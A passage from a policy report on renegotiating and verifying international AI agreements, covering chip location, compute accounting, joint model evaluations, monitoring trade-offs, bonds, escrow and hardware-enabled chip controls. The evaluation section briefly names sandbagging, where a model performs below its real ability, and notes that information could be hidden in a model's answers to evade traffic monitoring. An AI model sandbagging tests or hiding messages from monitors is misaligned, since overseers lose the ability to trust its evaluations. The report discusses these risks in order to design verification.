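| Conditions for relaxing limits | A new organisation proposes them and the parties must agree | Suggested in outline, with details open to debate |
| If the parties cannot agree that it is safe | The agreement can end | The limits are meant to continue |
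| A state that wants to leave | Four months' notice, in extraordinary circumstances | Outsiders face export controls and possibly sanctions or disruption of their AI projects |

The plans differ mainly in what happens if talks fail. Under Finke's plan, a party that wants to resume development can refuse to extend the agreement, so the others may have to offer it something to stay. Under MIRI's plan, that party needs the others' consent to relax the limits, so it is in the weaker position for as long as the agreement holds. But if it thinks the others will never consent, it has more reason to cheat or leave.

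Withdrawal terms can change that balance. Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement is about to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and a member should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. Of the 86 agreements in a study by Koremenos and Allison Nau, 28% had notice periods of four months or less. A short notice period protects the departing state but gives the remaining members less time to react. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

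MIRI's approach makes leaving the agreement unattractive. Scher and colleagues propose measures against outsiders that start with export controls and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a state's AI development. A departing member would presumably face the same measures. They would be much more effective against a small country than against the United States or China, on which the agreement mainly depends.

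Both plans would last much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example. They might still work, because that figure depends on invented payoffs and on unchecked growth in computing capacity. MIRI's draft would track new chips and confine large clusters to monitored sites, which could slow cheating and make it easier to detect. Finke's five-year review would let the parties adjust the monitoring, but they would need to meet much sooner if the response window was shrinking as fast as in Gan's example.

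## What verification can and cannot hold in place

Frequent reviews would let the parties adjust their monitoring, but even perfect monitoring protects an agreement only against secret breach. A party that expects its partner to notice has less to gain by cheating, but it can still openly demand new terms or refuse to go on, and inspectors cannot prevent that. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia openly suspended its participation in the transparency process of New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

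Verification can settle what happened, but the parties still have to bargain over what they want. When B claimed that a power shortage had idled a quarter of the shared cluster's machines, a trusted meter let A check whether the shortage was real. If B instead builds its own data centre and asks for a larger share of the cluster, the meter will show that the cluster is running normally, but that won't weaken B's bargaining position.

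### Checking shared compute

A party that shares computing capacity needs to know whether the promised chips exist and where they are, whether it received the hours it was due, and what the other users did with theirs.

Locating chips is the most advanced of these tasks. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rated six methods that the US government could deploy within about a year. They focus on export controls but expect the same methods to help monitor international agreements.

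| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Relatively established | Low | Low |
| Inspecting the site | Established | High | High |
| Inspecting by remote video | Relatively established | Medium | Moderate, during set-up only |
| Directing staff through a video tour | Relatively established | Medium | Moderate |
| Recalling random chips at short notice | New | High | Moderate |
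| Timing a chip's replies to a server | New | High | Low |

Even on-site inspectors can be deceived. American prosecutors alleged in a 2026 indictment that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly involved showing inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers, while one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors therefore need to check that the machines run and, ideally, verify the chips' identities cryptographically.

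A recall removes the need for a visit. The owner has a day or two to send a chip with a particular serial number to, say, an American embassy, which it would struggle to do if the chip had left the country. The burden would be small, since some chips need replacing each year anyway (about 0.45% in a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre).

Timing a chip's reply to a server can show roughly where the chip is, because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Engineers have built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own version. But the method cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, an owner can distort the timing, and anyone who gains control of the reference servers can falsify the results.

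All these methods check chips that the inspectors already know about. Finding undeclared chips is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. It traced just 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it was looking only for large sites. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

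This gap matters much more for a pause on AI development than for a shared cluster. A tenant needs its host to show that the promised machines are there, whereas parties to a pause need evidence that no secret machines exist anywhere. A sharing agreement has the same problem if it requires members to contribute all their chips, or a fixed proportion of them.

The compute hours delivered are fairly easy to check. The tenant can keep its own logs and occasionally run a standard job to see whether the machines are as fast as the host promised. Disputes are more likely over who caused a slow job, because a tenant's badly written code and a host's faulty network can cause similar slowdowns.

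Checking what other users did is much harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre records all its jobs, lets a verifier check the records, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden job. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier can account for 6.9 million, the other 300,000 are too few for a forbidden training run that needs a million. But at that rate, the unexplained hours would reach 1.2 million after four months. A cheat could also combine the spare hours of several data centres, which is why Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites.

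A verifier can check the records by rerunning some of the jobs, but only on a computer that neither side suspects of leaking secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to collect the evidence without a chip that both sides trust. A device on the data centre's outside connections would turn all the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if the data change. The verifier would receive only the hashes, but could later pick some at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Optical splitters would let each side watch what the other's equipment was doing.

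The number of checks needed does not depend on the volume of traffic. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks will find at least one false record 96% of the time. At 0.01%, the same number of checks will find one only 27% of the time, so the method is better at catching large frauds than small ones.

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated parts of the design but have not yet built and tested the hardware. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would miss anything that left the building by another route, and an operator might hide information in an AI model's ordinary answers.

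Researchers disagree sharply about how ready verification methods are. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states could already verify many AI agreements. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they studied need years of research before they are ready, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that current treaty proposals rely on tools that "do not yet exist at governance grade".

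The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because what states can verify depends on the agreement. Harack and colleagues consider pooled resources highly verifiable today, since members of a joint institution can normally see enough to prove that nobody is misusing what they contributed. A state can also verify a transfer of chips, provided it can tolerate the risk that the recipient will misuse them. But states cannot yet verify compliance with detailed rules about what data centres compute, and developing that ability would take perhaps five years of serious effort. By that reasoning, A and B could verify most of a cluster-sharing agreement now, while the United States would have to accept some risk about how the Emirates use the chips in Abu Dhabi.

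Scher and Thiergart add that physical access can often replace missing technology. If inspectors can walk through a data centre and install cameras, they can rely less on the chips themselves, but the host has to let them in.

### Checking a joint evaluation

When a laboratory reports that a model has passed a test, its partner needs to know that the same model is deployed. The laboratory could publish a hash of the tested model's weights and later show that the deployed model has the same hash. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can confirm which code and weights it is running. Simple versions were close to ready when they wrote, but they doubted existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

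A model can behave differently even when its weights are unchanged. A laboratory can change its instructions, connect it to new tools or remove a filter without altering the weights, so the parties would have to record the whole set-up. A tester with only API access, as in the draft pact between OpenAI and Anthropic, sees the answers but cannot be certain which model produced them.

The parties also need to know that the tests ran as agreed. A trusted execution environment can help by refusing to run any code unless both sides have approved it, while keeping the laboratory's weights and the tester's questions secret. But a test that runs as agreed may still measure the wrong thing. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that small changes in a test's wording can greatly change a model's score, and that Britain's institute has said evaluations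 cannot yet certify a system as safe. Harack and colleagues also list sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability, among the open problems.

Finally, the laboratory may report only its best results. Suppose a model has an even chance of passing a safety test on each attempt. If the laboratory runs the test five times, it has a 97% chance of getting at least one pass to report. The parties can reduce this problem without new technology by agreeing on a list of tests beforehand and publishing every result, including abandoned runs. A secure environment could also count the official attempts.

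However, neither method reveals whether the laboratory rehearsed on its own machines first. People may be the best source of that information. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for a wide range of claims, and both have strong precedents. An engineer who ran the rehearsals can report them even if no log survives.

### How transparency can defeat an agreement

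*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that states often refuse monitoring because the access that shows a state is complying can also show its rival how to defeat it. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) observes that more monitoring seems the obvious way to make agreements last, since a party whose every action was visible could never gain by cheating in secret.

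In one model of arms control, one state could secretly arm and the other monitors it. An agreement can hold only if the monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the agreement.

These conditions can conflict. In a simplified example, B would gain 10 from a breach that goes undetected and lose 30 if A discovered it, so B complies if the chance of discovery is at least 25%. A's inspectors also learn other secrets as they work, which A could use against B for a gain of 40 times the chance of discovery. If the agreement is worth 15 to A, A will keep to it only when that chance is no more than 37.5%. Any chance between 25% and 37.5% therefore satisfies both sides. But if B keeps twice as many valuable secrets near the inspected machines, A's limit falls to just under 19%, and no level of monitoring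 satisfies both.

Coe and Vaynman find that without such secrets, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because B can become transparent enough that cheating is no longer worthwhile. In the model, B can also expel the inspectors and then arm openly. A then knows at once and can respond, but loses the advantage of having its inspectors inside.

Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Inspections were technically possible, since the Allies had closely supervised German disarmament after 1919. But Britain feared that inspectors would find its stocks of war material dangerously low and that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise of protection.

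Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Nearly all the obstructed visits were to sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal security, such as his palaces and the offices of the agency that guarded him. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

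The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how narrower inspections can make an agreement possible. American negotiators first asked to inspect any missile site at any time, then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories on those terms. The two sides settled for much more limited access. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

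The historical evidence explains persuasively why governments refused particular inspections, but it is less persuasive on how often those refusals alone prevented an agreement. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, between the two rounds of missile talks, and wanted an agreement more than his predecessors had. That could explain both the treaty and the Soviet Union's greater willingness to accept inspections. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that Russia and China want to overturn the existing order, so they have no interest in the stability that the United States seeks from arms control. If so, better inspections would achieve little. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the milder point that enforcement matters only once both sides are open to a deal.

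Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later refined the argument in *Dual Use Deception*. Monitoring has to be more intensive when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, and it exposes more sensitive information when the technology is integrated into the rest of the armed forces and the economy. AI computing has both problems, since the same chips can run a chatbot or do work for an intelligence agency.

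### Weights, trade secrets and military work

In AI, the trade-off is mildest for model weights when the verifier only needs to confirm which model it is checking. A hash does this without revealing the weights, much as the sensor identified banned missiles. The risk is far greater if an evaluator needs the weights themselves, because a stolen copy works as well as the original and the owner can never recover it.

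Trade secrets are harder to protect, because records that look harmless one at a time can reveal a lot together. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that a series of summary reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, the same reports might show when its next model is due. The laboratory also has to consider what a rival could infer from stored records in a few years, using better AI systems.

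Daley's remedy is "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected party check what the inspectors collected and kept. Cankaya and colleagues' design does this for network traffic, because the operator can see every hash that leaves the building. Daley thinks no one has yet shown that an entire monitoring system could do it against a hostile state.

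Verification conflicts most sharply with military secrecy when one cluster runs both shared research and weapons simulations. An inspector who accounts for every chip-hour will learn how much time the armed forces use, but a government that hides those hours leaves a gap large enough to conceal a breach. The parties can avoid this by keeping military work in separate buildings, and Harack and colleagues recommend placing AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Separation works well for a shared cluster, because its members have no claim on each other's other machines, but it fails for a limit on all AI development, because the other side will then want to inspect the secret buildings.

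A neutral inspector could in principle see everything and report only whether each side was complying. But Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides must trust the inspector to report breaches and keep spies out. The CIA used the inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence, so a government might reasonably doubt that an inspector could keep spies out.

### What an alarm is worth in a negotiation

Monitoring can also lead to false accusations. Suppose that in 1,000 agreements like the one between A and B, B secretly diverts machine time in 50 of them each year. The monitoring system detects 90% of these breaches and raises a false alarm in 10% of the 950 honest cases. That makes 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 32% of alarms are correct.

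A's next move depends on what it believed before. Suppose A gets 55 from staying in the agreement if B is honest, 10 from staying if B is diverting time, and 30 from leaving.

| A's suspicion before the alarm | A's suspicion after the alarm | What A expects if it stays |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 40.5 |
| 12% | 55% | 30.2 |
| 20% | 69% | 23.8 |

If A thought there was a 5% chance that B was cheating, it should stay. At 20%, it should leave unless B offers it at least 6.2 more. An honest B gets 45 from the agreement and 20 without it, so it would offer up to 25 to keep A from leaving. Since B cannot tell how suspicious A was, A has a reason to claim that it had doubted B all along.

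A second check helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it clears an honest B nine times out of ten, and A's suspicion returns to its level before the first alarm. If both checks raise an alarm, A's suspicion rises from an initial 5% to 81%. Two readings from the same faulty sensor would be much weaker evidence. Frequent checks also produce frequent false alarms. With monthly checks and a 10% false-alarm rate, an honest party has a 72% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

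Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model. They expect that a modest number would not change their results, but that a high rate would make agreements harder to sustain because an honest party could be punished anyway.

Governments also bargain over how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but Daley emphasises that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty was acceptable, not scientific results. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

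Daley thinks AI could make such disputes worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival in doubt. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. A party that only wants better terms could start the same cycle by insisting that the existing evidence is inadequate.

The parties can reduce the incentive to exaggerate suspicions by agreeing in advance what counts as an alarm, who carries out a second check, and which terms stay in force until that check is finished. If the agreement guaranteed the suspected party its existing share of compute during the second check, the other party could still leave, but it could not demand a payment for waiting.

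### Who pays for the inspectors, and who controls them

Coe and Vaynman regard the cost of inspectors as negligible compared with the cost of an arms race, but in Gan's model the cost of monitoring rises until it ends the pause. The evidence supports Coe and Vaynman's view, at least for locating chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop software that locates chips by timing their replies, and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Even $12.5 million is less than 0.1% of the $15 billion a year that Anthropic originally agreed to pay SpaceX. Gan, however, is concerned with searching for secret data centres, which would cost far more than locating chips.

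If the parties agree on who pays for inspections at the same time as they settle everything else, it makes little difference which of them pays. Suppose inspections of the shared cluster cost 10 a year. The surplus falls from 50 to 40, and under Nash's rule A ends up with 50 and B with 40 after costs. If A pays the inspectors, B gives A a larger share to compensate. But if the parties add inspections later and keep the old division, whoever pays loses 10, so each will try to make the other pay.

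Whoever pays the inspectors can also gain influence over them. The factory auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully when a central fund paid them and the factories could not choose them. The members of a shared cluster could likewise pay fixed contributions into a fund several years ahead, so that none could punish an unwelcome report by cutting the budget. The cluster's operator would still control access to the site, so the agreement should also set a deadline for admitting inspectors.

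Once shared inspection equipment is installed, an agreement can continue in conditions that would have prevented the parties from making it. Suppose the equipment costs 30 to install and 5 a year to run. Two years before the cluster is due to close, its surplus falls to 12 a year. If the equipment is already there, the parties together gain 2 × (12 − 5) = 14 by continuing. If they had to install it first, they would lose 30 − 14 = 16.

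This support is weaker than the mutual dependence created by adapting machines and code to each other. Once the equipment is in place, a party that leaves for good loses its share of the 14, but the 30 can't be recovered whether it stays or leaves. If A paid for equipment inside B's building, B could threaten to remove it and demand better terms, as with any other sunk investment. Inspectors also take home what they have learned about the other side's sites, so the party that has learned more may find it easier to leave.

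Some of the investment in verification would also be useful outside an agreement, which makes it cheaper to start but gives the parties less reason to stay in the agreement. For example, the United States could build a network for locating chips to enforce its export controls, then offer it for use under an agreement. The United States would keep the network if the agreement ended, and China would have little trust in a network run only by American companies.

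Testing verification methods together may do more to build lasting commitment than any particular device. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear tests, and diplomats later used its work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley suggests that governments, laboratories and chip makers could begin similar work on AI before there is an agreement to verify. Daley also suggests much shorter cycles, because chips and training methods would change in less than twenty years.

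## Escrow, pledges and hardware controls

Even after inspectors prove a breach, someone still has to penalize the offender. The parties can prepare for this by handing over something valuable that they forfeit if they cheat, or by using hardware built to block violations. Both methods can deter a party from cheating alone. How well they withstand a change of terms depends on who receives the forfeit and whose consent the change requires.

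### Hostages and bonds

Medieval rulers sometimes guaranteed treaties by sending relatives to live at each other's courts as hostages. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) applied the idea to business. A supplier often has to build specialised equipment before it knows whether the buyer will want the goods. If the buyer hands over a hostage worth as much as the equipment, the supplier can build safely. Suppose A must spend 30 on a cooling system that only B's chips need. If B deposits 30 with A and forfeits it by cancelling, A takes no risk, and B bears the full cost of changing its mind.

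If A keeps B's deposit when B cancels, A could be so difficult to work with that B does cancel. A pledge should therefore be worth a lot to the party that gives it and little to the party that holds it. Williamson compared this to a king choosing which of two equally loved daughters to send as a hostage. The king should send the plainer one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her.

A bond is a hostage in the form of money or something similar. Suppose B could gain 10 by secretly taking machine time, A has a 25% chance of finding out, and B keeps the gain either way. A bond of F deters B if

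0.25 × F ≥ 10, or F ≥ 40.

If B also loses the 10 when A catches it, a bond of 30 is enough, since 0.25 × 30 = 0.75 × 10.

The bond must be larger if honest parties sometimes lose it by mistake. Suppose an honest B has a 5% chance of losing it this way each year. Cheating then raises B's chance of losing the bond by only 20 percentage points, so the bond must be 50. Mistakes would cost an honest B 2.5 a year on average, and borrowing the money at 5% would cost it another 2.5. B gains 25 a year from sharing the cluster, so it would still join. Breaches that are harder to detect require a larger bond, which makes joining less attractive.

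| Chance of detecting a breach | Bond needed | Yearly cost to an honest B | Does B join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 | 5 | Yes |
| 15% | 100 | 10 | Yes |
| 9% | 250 | 25 | Indifferent |
| 7% | 500 | 50 | No |

Requiring a second, independent alarm before B loses the bond does not necessarily help. With a 25% chance of detection and the same 5% error rate, it would cut mistaken forfeits from 5% to 0.25%, but also correct ones from 25% to about 6%. The bond would then have to rise to 167, which would cost an honest B almost 9 a year, mostly in interest.

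The parties could instead reserve the bond for the clearest cases. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists milder responses to ambiguous evidence, starting with requests for clarification and focused investigations. The inspecting side could then demand more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of computing clusters, or partial penalties.

### Bargaining over a forfeit

Suppose A catches B, and their agreement says that B's bond of 40 must be destroyed. A gains nothing if the bond is destroyed, so B can offer to pay A to cancel the penalty. If they split the 40 equally, B pays only 20. B can foresee this, so it expects a breach to cost 0.25 × 20 = 5, which is less than the 10 it gains.

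If B's forfeited bond goes to A instead, A will not waive it for free. Together the two gain nothing by cancelling the forfeit, because every unit B saves is one A loses. If A receives only part of the bond, they can still bargain over the rest.

| What the agreement does with the 40 | What B pays after bargaining | Expected cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys it | 20 | 5 |
| Gives 10 to A and destroys 30 | 25 | 6.25 |
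| Gives it all to A | 40 | 10 |

This resembles the penance that two laboratories can use after a breach, which also works because the victim profits from it. But a victim that profits from a forfeit has a reason to invent breaches. Suppose a false accusation costs A 2 to bring and has a 10% chance of success. A would gain 0.1 × 40 − 2 = 2 on average by bringing it. If A also had to pay 3 whenever an accusation failed, it would lose 0.7 on average. A genuine accusation with an 80% chance of success would still gain A more than 29 on average.

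A neutral arbiter helps because it gains nothing from either verdict. The United States and Iran used one to end the Tehran hostage crisis in 1981. The United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into a Bank of England account in the name of Algeria's central bank. The money was released once Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran. Iran also put $1 billion into an account to pay Americans who won claims against it before a tribunal, and promised to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. In 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had not kept this promise since 1992. Even when an arbiter rules that a bond has run too low, it may have no way to make a state replenish it.

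### Why an escrow agent cannot stop a joint change

A commercial escrow agent normally releases what it holds if both parties instruct it to. This is convenient when they have settled an honest dispute. But it means the agent protects each party from the other and does nothing to stop them from changing the terms together.

For a shared cluster, that may be all the parties want. It is more worrying in joint evaluation, where the tests are partly meant to protect the public. Suppose two laboratories agree to test each other's models before release, and each deposits 40, which goes to a public safety fund if it skips a test. If both are running late, they can sign a joint instruction, take back their deposits and release the models untested.

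The two laboratories could prevent this by giving the fund its own legal right to the money. Any change would then need the fund's signature as well as theirs, and a fund that was due 40 from each laboratory would have no reason to accept less. A fund that depended on the laboratories for future donations might accept less, however.

An outsider is easier to buy off when the penalty destroys something than when it transfers money. Mathias Dewatripont's *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (1988) shows that even then, a contract with an outsider can still have some force despite being open to renegotiation, if one party knows something the other does not.

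For example, suppose C hosts B's machines and has promised to shut them down for three months if B breaches its agreement with A. The shutdown would cost B either 10 or 40, with equal probability, and only B knows which. C would earn 8 from a shutdown by selling the spare electricity. After a breach, C names a price for leaving the machines on. If C knew B's cost, it would always ask for slightly less than that, and the machines would never stop. Since C doesn't know, it can ask for 10 and always get it, or ask for 40 and get it half the time. Asking for 40 earns C an average of 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 8 = 24, so C does that and the machines stop in half of all cases. A is better off than if they never stopped, but C had promised to stop them after every breach.

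The parties can also make a penalty automatic. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure rivals that fear its AI, cites the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a precedent. Under that agreement, any participant could notify the UN Security Council of a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and the United States could each veto such a vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran from the sanctions by themselves.

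Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025. They offered to delay the deadline if Iran met conditions that included cooperating with inspectors, but the talks failed and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions. The procedure made it harder to negotiate the penalty away, but each government still had to decide whether to apply it.

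### What the parties could put in escrow

An AI agreement could use several kinds of pledge, though some of the closest precedents come from other fields.

| Pledge | Who can seize or withhold it | How it loses value | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The escrow agent, or the government where the account is | Slowly, unless its owner becomes much richer | The American and Iranian accounts of 1981 |
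| Prepaid compute | The host | As the hours expire or rents fall | Upfront payments of up to 30% to cloud providers |
| Decryption keys | Anyone whose key is needed | At once, if someone obtains an unencrypted copy | Cold War missiles in Britain that needed a British and an American key |
| Model weights | The holder, by copying them | As better models appear | Software companies that leave source code with an escrow agent |
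| Chips abroad | The host government | As better chips appear, unless there is a shortage | The Abu Dhabi campus, though nobody designed it as a pledge |

Money is the simplest pledge, but even a very large amount may not deter a state. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. However, Russia had not posted the money as a bond and may have thought a freeze on that scale unlikely. Patell and Guest add that powerful AI could make its owner so rich that a large sum today would hardly matter. They suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or pledging something AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

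Prepaid compute protects only the host, which already has the money and controls the machines, so the host would need to post something too.

Keys let each party block the other without taking anything from it. Harack and colleagues describe a data centre that encrypts all its output with two keys, one from each party, so neither can read the output alone. Together they can decrypt anything, just as they can jointly instruct an escrow agent. In a variant, a neutral party holds a third key. If the system needs all three keys, the neutral party can veto a joint change, but it can also demand something in return for its consent. If any two keys are enough, the neutral party cannot block the other two when they agree, but it can side with one against the other.

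Model weights are a poor hostage in Williamson's sense, because the holder would find them very useful and could keep a copy after returning them. Encrypting the weights and leaving the key with a third party reduces this risk, though the two holders could still collude.

Chips in another country have an unusual advantage as a pledge, because their owner can keep using them. With escrow, it is usually hard to decide when to return the pledge, since a party could comply until it got its property back and then breach. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could avoid this problem by leaving a significant number of chips abroad indefinitely and using them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that a host government may detect violations on its own territory sooner than an international inspector would.

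The value of such a pledge is hard to keep stable. If chips lose a third of their value each year, a stock worth 60 covers a required bond of 40 for only one year. In a shortage like that of 2026, the same stock might gain value, and the host would be more tempted to take it.

### Hosting each other's chips

Two states could each keep some chips in the other's territory, but seizing them is less effective as a punishment when the other state can retaliate. Suppose each state's chips are worth 40 to it but only 10 to the other, which would lack the software and keys to make full use of them. If B breaches the agreement and A seizes B's chips, B can seize A's in return. Each state then loses 40 and gains 10, so punishing B leaves A 30 worse off. Returning the chips would make the two states 60 better off in total, so A has a strong reason to forgive B.

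If only B's chips are at risk, A gains 10 by seizing them and B loses 40. B might pay about 25 to get them back, so it would still lose something. But A would also gain by accusing B falsely, whereas under reciprocal hosting it would lose 30. Reciprocal hosting therefore protects honest states better but punishes dishonest ones less.

Both states could instead place their chips in a neutral country and let an arbiter decide when the host should seize them. B could then take A's chips in retaliation only by force. Patell and Guest point out that a state with very powerful AI might be able to do so. The host could make seizure by force harder by destroying the chips at the first sign of an attack, which would force the attacker to strike the host and its main target at the same time.

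### Chips that enforce the rules

Hardware controls could prevent a breach, whereas a bond only penalises it afterwards. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor to monitor all data and instructions going in and out. This processor could prove how the chip had been used without revealing the details, or block computations that broke a set of rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

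The rules could come from the chip's owner, a single government or a group of states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses Haydn Belfield's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", which would be between states. If one government controlled the rules, it could rewrite them, so the chips would do little to reassure its rivals.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) presents as most workable a version in which a few major states or blocs act as "approvers". Every approver would have to digitally sign any change to the rules, so no state could suddenly release its own chips from them. A state could still start making unrestricted chips, but this would take time, giving the others a chance to respond. No country currently has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips.

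The restrictions would at first cover very little of the world's computing capacity, because existing chips would not have the second processor. The states would also need to trust the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs each make a processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed. They also propose testing a random sample of finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors who tested one device in every thousand would have a 63% chance of testing at least one compromised device.

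Such a system is unlikely to be ready soon. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but thought early versions might have weaker security and simpler rules. They called Nvidia's "confidential computing", which encrypts work on its chips, an early step, though in April 2025 it did not yet support jobs that ran across several chips. In February 2026 Patell and Guest cited an estimate that the full technology might take "several years".

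### What happens when the signatures stop

Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, so nobody could keep using an old version. If the approvers had not signed a new set by then, the chips would lock. The parties would in effect have to renew the agreement every three months instead of renegotiating it occasionally, and a state could refuse to sign until it got something in return.

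In the cluster example, A gets 55 and B gets 45 if each can earn its outside option during a deadlock, but they get 50 each if neither can earn anything. B would gain 5 a year from an expiry rule that stopped all the machines, so a state behind in AI might well prefer such a rule. Aarne and Petrie think some people might welcome this, since it would let lagging states press for more safety or a fairer share of the benefits.

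To avoid a lock-out, the approvers could make it easier to extend old rules than to introduce new ones. The number of signatures needed for an extension then determines who can exploit a deadlock.

| Who must sign an extension | If talks on new rules fail | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Every approver | One refusal stops the chips | One state can demand concessions from all the others |
| A majority | The old rules continue if most approvers agree | Two of three approvers can gang up on the third |
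| Any one approver | The old rules can continue | A state agrees to stricter rules, then secretly extends the old ones for itself |

With only two approvers, a majority means both, so either one can block a decision by refusing. Chips that could prove which rules they were running would make a secret extension riskier, but a state could claim to have lost some chips and run them in a hidden data centre.

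The system could also fall back on a restrictive set of basic rules when the current ones expired. These would still allow small computations, which would limit the damage from a deadlock and protect ordinary users. Aarne and Petrie expect this fallback to be very difficult to build into early versions. They also consider a "ratchet", under which the rules could only become looser. It would protect users from abusive new restrictions, but also prevent states from tightening the rules if AI proved more dangerous than expected.

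Voting by a large majority would make it harder for one state to block a change, but easier for the others to act against that state, for example by slowing down a type of chip that only it used. If a change needed eight of ten votes, a state would need three votes to block it alone, and major powers would probably insist on having that many. Aarne and Petrie also warn that governments could use the technology to control their own citizens, so the two would limit it to specialised AI chips and keep it out of personal devices.

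### Would states stay in?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to argue that an agreement based on these chips could be stable. Cooperation between two states is worth 1 to each. If one secretly breaks the agreement, both end up in a race. The winner gets W unless the race ends in catastrophe, which happens with probability p. The loser gets 0, as do both states after a catastrophe. If the state that cheats first has a chance q of winning, it prefers to cooperate as long as

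W × (1 − p) × q < 1.

The table shows the chance of winning at which cheating starts to pay.

| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe (p) | Cheating pays if the chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

Aarne and Petrie regard 1.5 and 10% as reasonable values. With these, a cheater would need almost three-to-one odds of winning for racing to be worthwhile, which is unlikely if its rival can detect the breach quickly. But if winning is worth 3 instead of 1.5, a state prefers to race even without a head start, because an even chance of winning is enough.

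The paper states that cheating is never worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 1/W, but the inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/W. When W is 1.5, the correct threshold is one in three, not two in three, so in that case the model is more favourable to cooperation than the paper suggests.

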